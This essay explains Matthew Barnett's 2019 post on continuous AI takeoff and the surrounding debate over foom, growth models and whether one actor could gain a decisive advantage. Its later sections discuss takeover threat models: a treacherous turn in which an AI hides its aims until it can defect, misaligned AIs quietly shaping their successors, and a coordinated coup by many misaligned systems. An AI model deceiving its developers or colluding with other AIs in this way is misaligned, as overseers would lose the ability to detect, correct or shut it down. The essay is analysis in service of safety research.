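# Matthew Barnett's "Misconceptions about continuous takeoff" and what continuity does not imply

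## Up to 2019: what the takeoff dispute was about

Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) is a short post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing the risks of advanced AI. Barnett expects AI to develop without a sudden leap by any one project, and he wrote the post because people kept misreading that view. The post lists five misreadings and answers each.

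"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. By 2019 people had been arguing for more than ten years about what that period would look like, and Barnett assumes his readers know the argument. Much of it goes back to a debate between two bloggers.

### One project against the world

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued online about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts. They agreed that machine intelligence would matter enormously and would more likely than not arrive within a century. Hanson thought they disagreed most about how likely it was that a single AI, written by programmers, would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly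 powerful. He put the chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

This event, in which one AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world's ability to control it, is called "foom" or a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky's mechanism was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps to build still better AI. He contrasted this with earlier kinds of progress, where the thing doing the improving stayed roughly fixed while its products accumulated. Natural selection produced brains, but brains did not redesign natural selection, and scientists have accumulated discoveries for centuries with much the same brains as the first farmers. He argued that an AI that can rewrite its own design has no such fixed part, so each gain in ability also speeds up the next. Yudkowsky expected the AI's ability to stay flat while it was too weak to improve itself much, then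 to foom once it passed a threshold.

Yudkowsky also offered a toy model. While humans do the research, computing power y grows exponentially with time, so y = e^t. If the researchers are instead software running on the computers they design, they think faster as y rises, and the growth rate naively becomes dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, and it reaches infinity at t = C. He claimed only that real growth would follow this curve for as long as the human-driven trend would have stayed exponential, not that it would reach infinity.

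Hanson found this kind of mathematics unpersuasive. An equation can easily go to infinity if it includes only two things that speed each other up and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the total has usually grown at a plain exponential rate, with rare jumps to a faster one.

Hanson's historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing, but within a few years it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The comparison baffled Yudkowsky, and it does seem weak on the point he cared about, because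 Engelbart's tools never redesigned his own mind.

Hanson also expected fast change. He thought the most likely route to machine intelligence was whole brain emulation, which means running a human mind as software (an "em"). Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), which catalogues how people had used the term, attributes to Hanson the view that machine intelligence could make world output double on a timescale of months. If output doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

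Hanson denied that one project would collect the gains. He found it hard to see how the first team with a working em could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, and he expected information to leak. Near the end of the debate he wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". If AI systems improve mainly by accumulating what he called content, meaning many small, modular features that developers can copy and trade, the whole industry may grow very fast without any single firm gaining a large lead. If progress depends mostly on architecture, the deep design of the system, a few insights might put one team far ahead. Hanson calculated that twenty such insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough to beat the rest of the world.

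Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about whether anyone else could catch up or step in, and clock time mattered less to them than the later vocabulary suggests. Yudkowsky thought a foom might take weeks, but he said his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

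Hanson's picture also met objections that did not depend on a foom. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, pointed out that a government could scan a handful of loyal experts and run millions of copies at high speed. Because the copies would start with identical aims, they would be far more cohesive than any human cartel, and even a short lead might then be decisive. Hanson doubted that early ems would be so cooperative. Yudkowsky worried that even if no AI outran the other AIs, the AIs as a group could outrun humans and agree to exclude them. Hanson thought the AIs would find this hard to do without wrecking the institutions, such as property rights, that they would need to keep the peace among themselves.

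### Bostrom's clock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped much of this vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and sorted takeoffs by duration. He measured from the point when a system is roughly at human level to the point when one is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom cared about duration because it affects how much people can do during a takeoff. If it lasts decades, governments can react and developers can test a series of gradually stronger systems. Nobody can do much in a few hours, so in that case much depends on the situation inside the leading project.

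These classes are easy to remember, but they can put opposing positions from the earlier dispute in the same class. Yudkowsky's two-year foom is "moderate" on this scale, although it ends with one AI in control. An em economy might make the same progress in two years with thousands of competing firms still in business. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* also records a complaint that calendar time is the wrong unit, and that the amount of work needed to align the systems would be better, though harder to measure.

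### Christiano's doublings

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead defined "slow" takeoff in terms of economic growth. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.) In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling arrives without a complete four-year doubling before it. Barnett later added a "no takeoff" category for people who think output will never double in a year.

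An economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. This gives the following figures.

| Yearly growth | Time for output to double |
| --- | --- |
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by present standards. Christiano took 3% a year as the present growth rate, and a slow takeoff needs about six times that for four years. This is only the warning stage. If the one-year doubling followed immediately, the world would get in five years the growth that would take about 47 years at 3%.

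Christiano expected this order of events because he thought merely very powerful AI would exist before incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems could not produce 100% annual growth, but they might produce 50%, which doubles output in about 20 months. He thought the gap between the two stages would probably be years, rather than months or decades. He described the fast view as one where growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. On this view, whoever builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level ability, gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination.

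This is why he said that a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner. If a fast and a slow takeoff reach superintelligence on the same date, the world just before that date looks much like 2018 in the fast case, while in the slow case weaker systems have already been remaking the economy for years. Any plan for handling AGI then has to work while that change is under way. The comparison depends on holding the date fixed, which Yudkowsky refused to do when he and Christiano discussed the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

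Estimates of gross world product suggest that every economic acceleration since 3000 BC, including the Industrial Revolution, was "slow" in this sense. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, checked these estimates for any period in which output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the time farming began, without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Records for that earlier period are sparse, and all figures for ancient output are rough reconstructions, so the exact count is not very reliable.

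### Why jumps should be rare

Katja Grace of AI Impacts approached the question through technology rather than output. She defined a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend predicted. She measured its size by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. If the best program at some task has been gaining 10 points a year, a new program that beats it by 100 points represents ten years of progress. If the field had been gaining 50 points a year, the same 100 points would represent only two years. A field can therefore move very quickly without a discontinuity.

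Choosing the measure and deciding how to extend the trend still require judgment, which Grace openly acknowledged using. She also said, in a reply preserved in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, that she was usually comparing one system with the previous one. On her account, a sudden improvement during training matters only if the finished system is far ahead of its predecessor.

The main argument for expecting continuity is economic. If something is valuable, many people are already working on it and have made the improvements within reach. Whoever gets to the next version first is competing with people who have something nearly as good. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as the real one. He thought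 this reasoning had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano thought the best counterargument was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species are closely related, yet only humans build power stations. If the last system before AGI is like a chimp, it will be of little use and the takeoff will be fast. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so that ability could rise abruptly as a side effect of something else. In human technology, too, features that nobody is optimizing often change abruptly. AI developers will be optimizing for usefulness throughout, so it should rise more steadily.

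This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it shows that the argument assumes many people are trying and near misses are worth something. The second assumption fails for a nuclear bomb, because a lump of uranium just short of critical mass won't explode.

In the comments under *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, a reader raised AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that beat the professional Go player Fan Hui. Barnett thought AlphaGo had been a discontinuity in Go. He guessed that this was because DeepMind had spent far more on the game than anyone else, and he expected such funding gaps to be much smaller for systems that make money. Another commenter quoted a passage by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage that casts doubt on whether there was a discontinuity. It says that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go within four years,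 which was one year off. Another commenter pointed out that very few groups were then aiming explicitly at AGI, with DeepMind by far the best funded, so AGI might resemble Go after all if it was closer than people thought. The commenter found this implausible, but the possibility shows that the case for continuity rested partly on who was investing in what, which can change.

### How the words ran together

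"Soft" was introduced as the opposite of "hard", so strictly it meant only that no single AI would outpace the rest of the world. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, and Christiano later used it for one in which doublings of economic output come in a particular order. People also called Hanson's view slow, apparently because he rejected foom, even though he expected output to double in months.

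The term "continuous" came late to the dispute. Barnett took the word from an issue of Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* and used it for the opposite of Grace's idea of a discontinuity, meaning AI that develops roughly in line with past trends. Some readers would have preferred "gradual" or "incremental", since a mathematically continuous curve can still be almost vertical.

A December 2024 version of LessWrong's reference page *AI Takeoff* still gives "soft" and "hard" as synonyms for "slow" and "fast". It describes a soft takeoff as an AGI improving itself over years or decades, so Yudkowsky's two-year foom would count as soft.

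## 2019: Barnett's definition, and his claims about speed and self-improvement

Barnett published *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* in the autumn of 2019, no later than 6 November, when the *Alignment Newsletter* carried a summary of it. The post makes five claims:

1. A continuous takeoff can be fast.
2. It can still leave one country or company far more powerful than the rest.
3. People can expect one without believing that ems will come first.
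4. It is compatible with recursive self-improvement.
5. Whether takeoff is continuous affects which kinds of AI safety work are worth doing.

Barnett uses "continuous takeoff" to mean that powerful AI develops "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress". He adds that there is "no point at which a single project lunges forward" and builds an AI much more competent than anything before it. He joins the two with "that is", as if they were the same condition, but either can hold without the other. If somebody published a trick that every lab adopted within a month, progress would break its trend, but no single project would pull ahead. If a field had fallen behind its old trend, one project could leap past everyone else and land roughly back on it.

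### Fast without a leap

Barnett preferred "continuous" to the older labels "slow" and "soft" because he thought how long a takeoff took mattered less than whether some project would break with earlier trends. The word never fully replaced "slow". A later LessWrong post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, urged people to stop using a label that outsiders would misread, and predicted that "continuous" would not catch on because it had too many syllables.

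Barnett's example of progress that was both fast and continuous is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Developers train two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real photographs. In 2014 GANs produced crude black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 their faces were nearly photorealistic. He argues that no single paper in those four years made a large jump. Each improved slightly on the last and used more computing power.

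One commenter didn't accept this as evidence for a quick takeoff. Hardly anyone had cared about generating faces before 2014. Then researchers started trying to do it, the number of GAN papers went from a few to thousands per year, and computing budgets jumped. The commenter thought researchers could have made far better faces in 2014 if they had already been trying for a while. But people have been aiming at general intelligence all along, and have presumably used up the easy gains.

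Barnett replied that he had offered GANs only as an example of something that was continuous but still quick by the standard of a human life. He allowed that there might have been a discontinuity in 2014, when faces first became a target, and said he wasn't proposing GANs as a model for AGI. This seems a fair defence of a modest claim, because one example is enough to show that progress can be both fast and continuous, though it is almost no evidence of how often that happens. But even the modest claim rests on Barnett's impression of the papers. The post gives no measure of face quality and no trend line, both of which are needed to check for a discontinuity in Grace's sense.

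### What happened to GAN video

In the post, Barnett also predicted that GAN video would improve as GAN faces had, starting with simple low-resolution clips and gradually reaching high definition (HD). He said it would be unusual for someone to produce HD video with a GAN in late 2019.

In one sense, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) had already done so in *Video-to-Video Synthesis*, which presented a GAN that made videos of street scenes in 2K resolution (about 2,000 pixels across) lasting up to 30 seconds. But the GAN needed an input video, such as one that marked which parts of each frame were road, car or building. The layout and movement came from the input, and the GAN filled in the appearance.

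Making video without that kind of guide was much harder, and Barnett had the state of the art about right. A few months before his post, Clark, Donahue and Simonyan trained a GAN on around 500,000 YouTube clips of human actions, described in *Adversarial Video Generation on Complex Datasets* (2019). Given only a category such as "riding a bike", it could produce 12 frames, about one second, at 256 × 256 pixels, or 48 frames at 128 × 128. A survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (2020), described video made from pure noise as usually a few seconds long and limited to simple content such as moving faces.

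Another group reached a resolution of 512 × 512 in 2020. In April 2021 Tian, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *A Good Image Generator Is What You Need for High-Resolution Video Synthesis*, reached 1024 × 1024, slightly more pixels than the smallest HD format. They took an image GAN that could already draw sharp pictures, left it unchanged, and trained a second network to find a path through the pictures it could draw, so that neighbouring points on the path looked like neighbouring frames. This took about a tenth of the training time of earlier video GANs.

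So the width of the best clips doubled roughly once a year, which fits the forecast well. The comparison is rough because Clark and colleagues generated clips of 600 kinds of human action, while Tian and colleagues worked with faces, time-lapse skies and a smaller set of actions.

In March 2023, *MotionVideoGAN* (2023) still called long, high-resolution video without a guide a challenging problem for GANs. By then, researchers were turning to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps to produce a picture. *VideoCrafter1* (2023), an open diffusion model released that October, made clips of 1024 × 576 pixels. They lasted only two seconds and had fewer pixels per frame than the best GAN clips of 2021, but users could describe the scene they wanted in words. By the end of 2025, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assumed in *HiStream* that high-resolution video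 would be made with diffusion, and they sped up their baseline by a factor of more than 100. *Back to Pixels* (2026), from November 2026, used diffusion to make video at 960 × 1664.

Someone who extrapolated progress in GAN video in 2019 would have been right for about two years, but would have done better to extrapolate computer-generated video in general, because the field then moved to other methods. Barnett's definition concerns how capable the systems are, so a change of method is not a discontinuity unless capability jumps as well. But a forecaster still has to choose what to extrapolate, and that choice later caused more trouble for the definition.

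### AlphaGo

Barnett conceded that AlphaGo had probably been a discontinuity, and he guessed that DeepMind's spending was the cause. The details of the project support his guess. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on it, and the largest version ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than any earlier Go program had used. Extra hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength.

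Progress in computer chess, which attracted serious effort for decades, looks much smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump larger than ten years of earlier progress. The jump it singled out, in 2008, equaled four years of earlier progress.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, arguing that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability (quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*). He said AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". This is an objection to inferring small gains from small technical improvements, as Barnett did about GANs. DeepMind's spending partly answers it, since much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware that nobody else had devoted to Go, but some research steps may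 still bring large gains cheaply. It would help to know how good DeepMind's discarded versions were, a question also raised on the wiki page. If there were many, each a little better than the last, Go ability may have risen fairly smoothly inside the company and looked like a jump only from outside.

AlphaGo also shows how the two parts of Barnett's definition can give different answers. Computer Go took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which it reached in 2017 according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Hiroshi Yamashita's extrapolation from 2011 missed by only a year or two. Superhuman Go therefore arrived roughly on trend, but it did so because a single project lunged forward.

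GAN faces and AlphaGo both began with a neglected goal that suddenly attracted money and talent. For faces, the money and talent were spread over thousands of papers that built on one another, while for Go, most went to one company.

### Ems and self-improvement

Barnett's claim about brain emulations (ems) is mainly historical. In 2008 so few people argued against foom that anyone who did was probably a supporter of Hanson, who expected ems. By 2019 Christiano and AI Impacts were arguing against a sudden leap without relying on ems, and Hanson's own argument about locality had never depended on them either.

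Self-improvement is more difficult, since Barnett had found it to be one of the main reasons people gave for expecting a discontinuity. The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

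Barnett answered that by the time anyone has an ultraintelligent machine, somebody will already have one that is almost ultraintelligent, so the new machine will have only a modest advantage over humanity and all the existing machines combined. This is a good reply to the idea that one machine will suddenly outclass everything else. But it doesn't refute Good's conclusion, because a long series of machines, each slightly better than the last, could still leave humans far behind.

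*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* mentions a related idea from Eric Drexler, who expects AI to consist of many specialised services. He doesn't think systems divide neatly into self-improving and not self-improving. At one extreme, the whole world works on improving a system, and at the other, a system improves itself with almost no outside help. People already use technology to make better technology, so on this view recursive improvement is under way and the open question is how local it will become.

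Barnett then considered the objection that growth will be exponential, so even a slight advantage will compound into a large one. He replied that exponential growth is normal for economies and involves no sudden surge. A commenter thought he had answered the wrong objection, because the usual worry about an intelligence explosion is that growth will be *faster* than exponential.

Two equations show why this matters. Let x be the capability of AI and k a constant. If dx/dt = kx, capability grows in proportion to itself, and every doubling takes the same time. If dx/dt = kx², the proportional growth rate itself rises with capability. Growth is then hyperbolic, with the solution x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting level, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

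| Months | Exponential (dx/dt = kx) | Hyperbolic (dx/dt = kx²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 24 | 4 | infinite |

The hyperbolic doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, which add up to 24 months. The tenth takes about 17 hours. No real system would reach infinity, but the curve has no jump before month 24. Someone who measured capability often enough would always find that the latest system was only slightly better than the one before.

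A small lead also develops very differently under the two kinds of growth. Suppose two projects each improve only their own AI, and one starts 10% ahead. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 10% ahead forever. If both grow hyperbolically, the leader's capability goes to infinity just before month 22, when its rival has reached only 11 times its starting level. The rival is following the same curve about two months behind. So one project can end up far more capable than all the others without any break in the curve. This result assumes that the projects keep their gains to themselves, which Hanson doubted they could do.

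Barnett accepted that people who expected faster-than-exponential growth had understood the difference between continuous and discontinuous takeoff, but he questioned why anyone should expect such growth to last. He said most systems with a feedback loop don't grow hyperbolically, and he would need strong theoretical reasons to think AI would. The commenter, who wasn't committed to defending the idea, replied that Yudkowsky had distinguished an intelligence explosion from merely exponential growth years earlier, and that growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. For example, if dx/dt = kx ln x and x starts above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter but capability never becomes infinite. An AI that grew like this could still outpace any attempt to control it, so doubts about hyperbolic growth don't rule out a loss of control.

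AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from which Barnett took his idea of a discontinuity, treats the same case differently. It says an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, although it could look much like one to the people living through it. AI Impacts shares Barnett's empirical doubt, which is that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate. It says it would take the argument more seriously if there were a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models predicted very fast growth.

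By this standard, the hyperbolic curve in the table is a continuous takeoff, but in his reply to the commenter, Barnett seems to treat it as discontinuous. Both readings are possible because he doesn't specify whether "past progress" in his definition means the level of capability, its growth rate, or how the growth rate has been changing.

### Which past progress?

The word itself is part of the difficulty. One of the readers who preferred "gradual" pointed out that a fast takeoff involves rapid changes in a growth rate, which can happen without any jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point on the slope is barely lower than the one a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress can be continuous even though AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by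 economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

Flo, who summarised Barnett's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, worried that the definition was too broad to be very useful, because a self-improving agent might improve slowly enough to count as continuous and still be very hard to deal with once deployed, especially if its developer already had a significant lead. Barnett could answer that such an agent violates the second part of his definition, since a single project ends up far ahead. Whether it does depends on what the agent is compared with. Barnett compares each AI with the projects before it, and he doesn't say whether these include the agent's own earlier versions. If they do, an agent that improves itself a little every day never lunges forward, so it satisfies that part of the definition.

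Barnett returned to the definition in February 2020, in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, and raised a problem with it himself. Hanson had argued that economic history is a series of growth modes, each faster than the last. If that is right, Barnett wrote, continuous takeoff as he had defined it "is in trouble". Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so anyone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century without foreseeing the Industrial Revolution would have been badly wrong about the nineteenth. He concluded that extrapolation is hard in general because the result depends on which part of the past one extrapolates from.

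This concession matters because it makes whether a takeoff is continuous depend partly on who was forecasting it. Someone who extrapolates growth within the present mode expects a few per cent a year, and would call an economy that doubled every month a huge break with the past. Someone who extrapolates the series of modes might see the same economy as the next mode in the series. Barnett's definition doesn't specify which extrapolation to use. Christiano's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that one doubling of output come before another.

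The 2020 post also restates the definition, keeping the sentence about following past trends but leaving out the part about a single project lunging forward. Whether one system or group outpaces the others now comes under separate headings, such as "individual" and "collective" takeoff. This makes the term cleaner, but calling a takeoff continuous no longer implies anything about how far ahead the leader might be.

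## From 2019 on: can one actor pull ahead, and can failures be fixed as they appear?

In the 2019 post, Barnett argued that a large gap in power doesn't show that a discontinuity has happened. His example was the rifle. Western European countries used the technology of the Industrial Revolution to conquer much of the world, and nations rich enough to make rifles had a large advantage over those that weren't. But as far as Barnett could tell, rifles improved only slightly each decade, with no breakthrough that suddenly made them far more useful. A country or company might likewise pull far ahead in AI while the technology improved smoothly.

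This shows that gradual progress and conquest are compatible. It doesn't show that one actor could end up above everyone else, because several European powers had good rifles and kept one another in check. Daniel Kokotajlo argued for that stronger claim in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), a post that Barnett cites.

### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo used "soft takeoff" to mean a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a description he had heard from Christiano. He accepted this for the sake of argument, but still put the chance at 30% or more that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

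Barnett argued from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. So a country that got 30 years ahead of everyone else in this period could have taken over the world. If the next transition runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage.

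Kokotajlo used a toy model to show that a project can get that far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. Each project can use every published innovation plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most innovations to use, even if the others together discover far more. He expected projects to keep their secrets fairly well, because people and institutions would leak at roughly their usual rate while research sped up around them. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. A project could also be funded without selling anything. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept paying.

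In Barnett's scenario, leaks and spying cut the leader's one-year lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range looks like a slip, because at 10 to 100 times the Industrial Revolution's speed, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. The leader would reach the 30-year mark only if the takeoff were at least 60 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution.

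Another reader thought Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the industry of that time couldn't have supplied them, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. Someone else pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from countries that already made up a good part of the world. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double almost 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's people and income, and ruled the region three years later.

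Christiano objected that a company that hoards its technology should fall behind companies that sell theirs and spend the revenue on developing more. Kokotajlo came to think this would happen quickly in a booming economy, where investors who could fund the leading project one year could not afford to a few years later. He suggested that a government could avoid this by taxing the growing economy and putting the money into a secret project. A company might also sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as a commenter said Google does with its search engine. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he remained sceptical about companies.

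### Leads in ideas and leads in months

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published a *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He first restated the original argument more clearly. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and leads of that size are fairly common today. The leader would also have a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years, since it could hoard discoveries, attract talent and investment, and lobby for rules that hold competitors back. He then explained why the claim about keeping the lead fails. Many commenters had attacked that claim, but as far as he could tell, none had found the real mistake.

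He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. Suppose two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same thing happens if every project hoards all its ideas. Now suppose 90% of the front car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as it would if 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public research. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. If the leader produces only a small fraction of the world's progress, keeping a 3-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as it was to turn a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

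If capability doubles every T months, an actor L months ahead is 2^(L/T) times as capable as its rival. The middle column below keeps the lead at six months. The last column instead assumes that the rival learns enough from the leader to keep the capability ratio at 1.4.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage if it stays six months ahead | Leader's head start if its advantage stays at 1.4 times |
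| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

None of these cases involves a jump. If capability doubles every month, a leader six months ahead has a system 64 times as capable as its rival's best, even though that system is only about 17% better than the one the leader had a week earlier. The ratio between the leader's capability and its rival's stays the same while both grow at the same constant rate. It grows only if progress speeds up while the leader stays six months ahead, or if the leader grows faster than its rival.

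Kokotajlo recommended leaving his 2019 post out of LessWrong's review of that year's posts. In his review of the post and the discussion under it, he described an automatic force that makes a decisive advantage unlikely to the extent that many actors share in the takeoff. He still thought a corporation could gain such an advantage, and that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He imagined the corporation gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war, with help from its technology, and usually after AIs it had built or bought had taken over the corporation.

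### Many countries or many AIs

A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that power can be concentrated among countries without being concentrated among AI systems. Each country might have one or two AI systems, with one country's much better than the rest, or each economy might use many systems of varying ability, with one country's better on average. The commenter thought the second case was more like the Industrial Revolution. Countries would probably want to trade and negotiate as well as fight, and the systems in a conquered country would still have some influence. So the history of European conquest is weak evidence that a single AI could dominate the others.

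Barnett agreed that these were different and found it hard to see how the first case could arise without a discontinuity. He could see it happening if a single AI system were so expensive to run that only a few very rich organisations could own one. But he said that machine learning systems are usually hard to train and easy to deploy, and that a trained AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is easy to copy and distribute. The commenter answered that most computing power already went into deployment, and Barnett said he had meant the cost of running one copy.

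Cheap copying makes it easier to spread AI, but whoever holds the original decides who gets the copies. A company could keep its best system to itself and run a million copies of it. If the copies all have the same aims, they are closer to one very powerful AI than to an economy of different ones. Shulman made the same point about emulated experts in 2008.

### Stopping AIs that defect

Barnett's last claim was that the usefulness of many approaches to AI safety depends quite a bit on whether takeoff is continuous. He had met people who thought they could set aside their disagreement about takeoff because safety work is valuable either way. *Continuity Assumptions* goes further than Barnett and treats people's intuitions about continuity as one of the main sources of disagreement about AI safety.

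Barnett's example was the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts against its developers once they can no longer stop it. Developers could take extreme care in advance to ensure that no system lies about its intentions. Or they could deal with defecting systems as they appear, for instance by shutting down a deployed system when they notice it pursuing something they never intended.

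If an AI might suddenly become far more capable than the rest of civilisation, developers have to get its values right the first time. Barnett found it more promising to shut down systems as they go wrong if takeoff is continuous. Each AI would be only slightly better than the ones before it, including the ones monitoring it, and no single system would have more power than all earlier projects combined. He thought a failure would probably look more like a bad product launch than sudden world domination, and gave the example of Windows Vista, Microsoft's poorly received 2007 operating system. He acknowledged that future AGIs would differ from today's products in important ways. But he wrote that if a continuous takeoff is more likely, researchers should concentrate on problems that people can't solve as they come up.

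One commenter used Barnett's premise to argue against him. If a misaligned AI is too weak to win, it has no reason to defect yet. It can operate alongside existing systems, subtly influence how later ones turn out, and wait. If the usual way of building AIs keeps producing misaligned ones, most AIs will eventually be misaligned, and people can't easily use them to shut down the ones that defect.

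Barnett replied that some AI would try to defect and fail before any AI succeeded, and that developers would learn from the failure and patch later systems. He added that he was not endorsing this as a standard for safety. The commenter had already agreed that a continuous takeoff gives more warning, since some weaker systems will presumably defect early. But Barnett also said that he would count it as a successful defection if an AI could hide its intentions indefinitely. So he was in effect predicting that developers will catch some AI hiding its aims before another hides them successfully. That seems likely if weaker AIs are worse at hiding, but developers would have trouble checking it because they have no record of the AIs they missed.

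A second objection applies even if no single AI is stronger than humanity and the aligned AIs put together. Suppose developers can easily build superhuman AIs that are misaligned but can't build aligned ones. Since these AIs can't take over, they mostly follow instructions, and companies make a lot of money deploying them. Each deployment adds only a little risk, but at some point that is hard to predict, the misaligned AIs are strong enough together to take control in a cascade of failures. By 2021 Kokotajlo thought something similar was the most plausible disaster. In the comments on his review, he compared it to a coup, with powerful AIs deciding together that it was time to defect.

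This seems to be the most serious problem for Barnett's argument, because it can arise without a discontinuity or an unusually powerful system. He compared each new AI with everything that came before it, but that comparison is right only if the earlier AIs would side with humans.

### Finding a fault without being able to fix it

Developers might also detect misalignment without knowing how to fix it. One commenter compared this to a decision the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. The decision seemed minor but was still causing security holes decades later. The commenter expected even a careful project with a lead of several years to fail by default. Its systems would keep failing their tests, and fixing the underlying problem might mean throwing away years of work. The project would then lose its lead, ignore some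 of the tests, or keep patching until a system slipped through a loophole.

Others were more hopeful. One argued that taking over the world is harder than understanding human values, so an AI capable of a takeover would have much of what it needed to understand them. Another thought a perfect test for misalignment would be most useful during training, because developers could go back to the point where the AI went wrong and try something else. That commenter agreed that real tests would be much less reliable.

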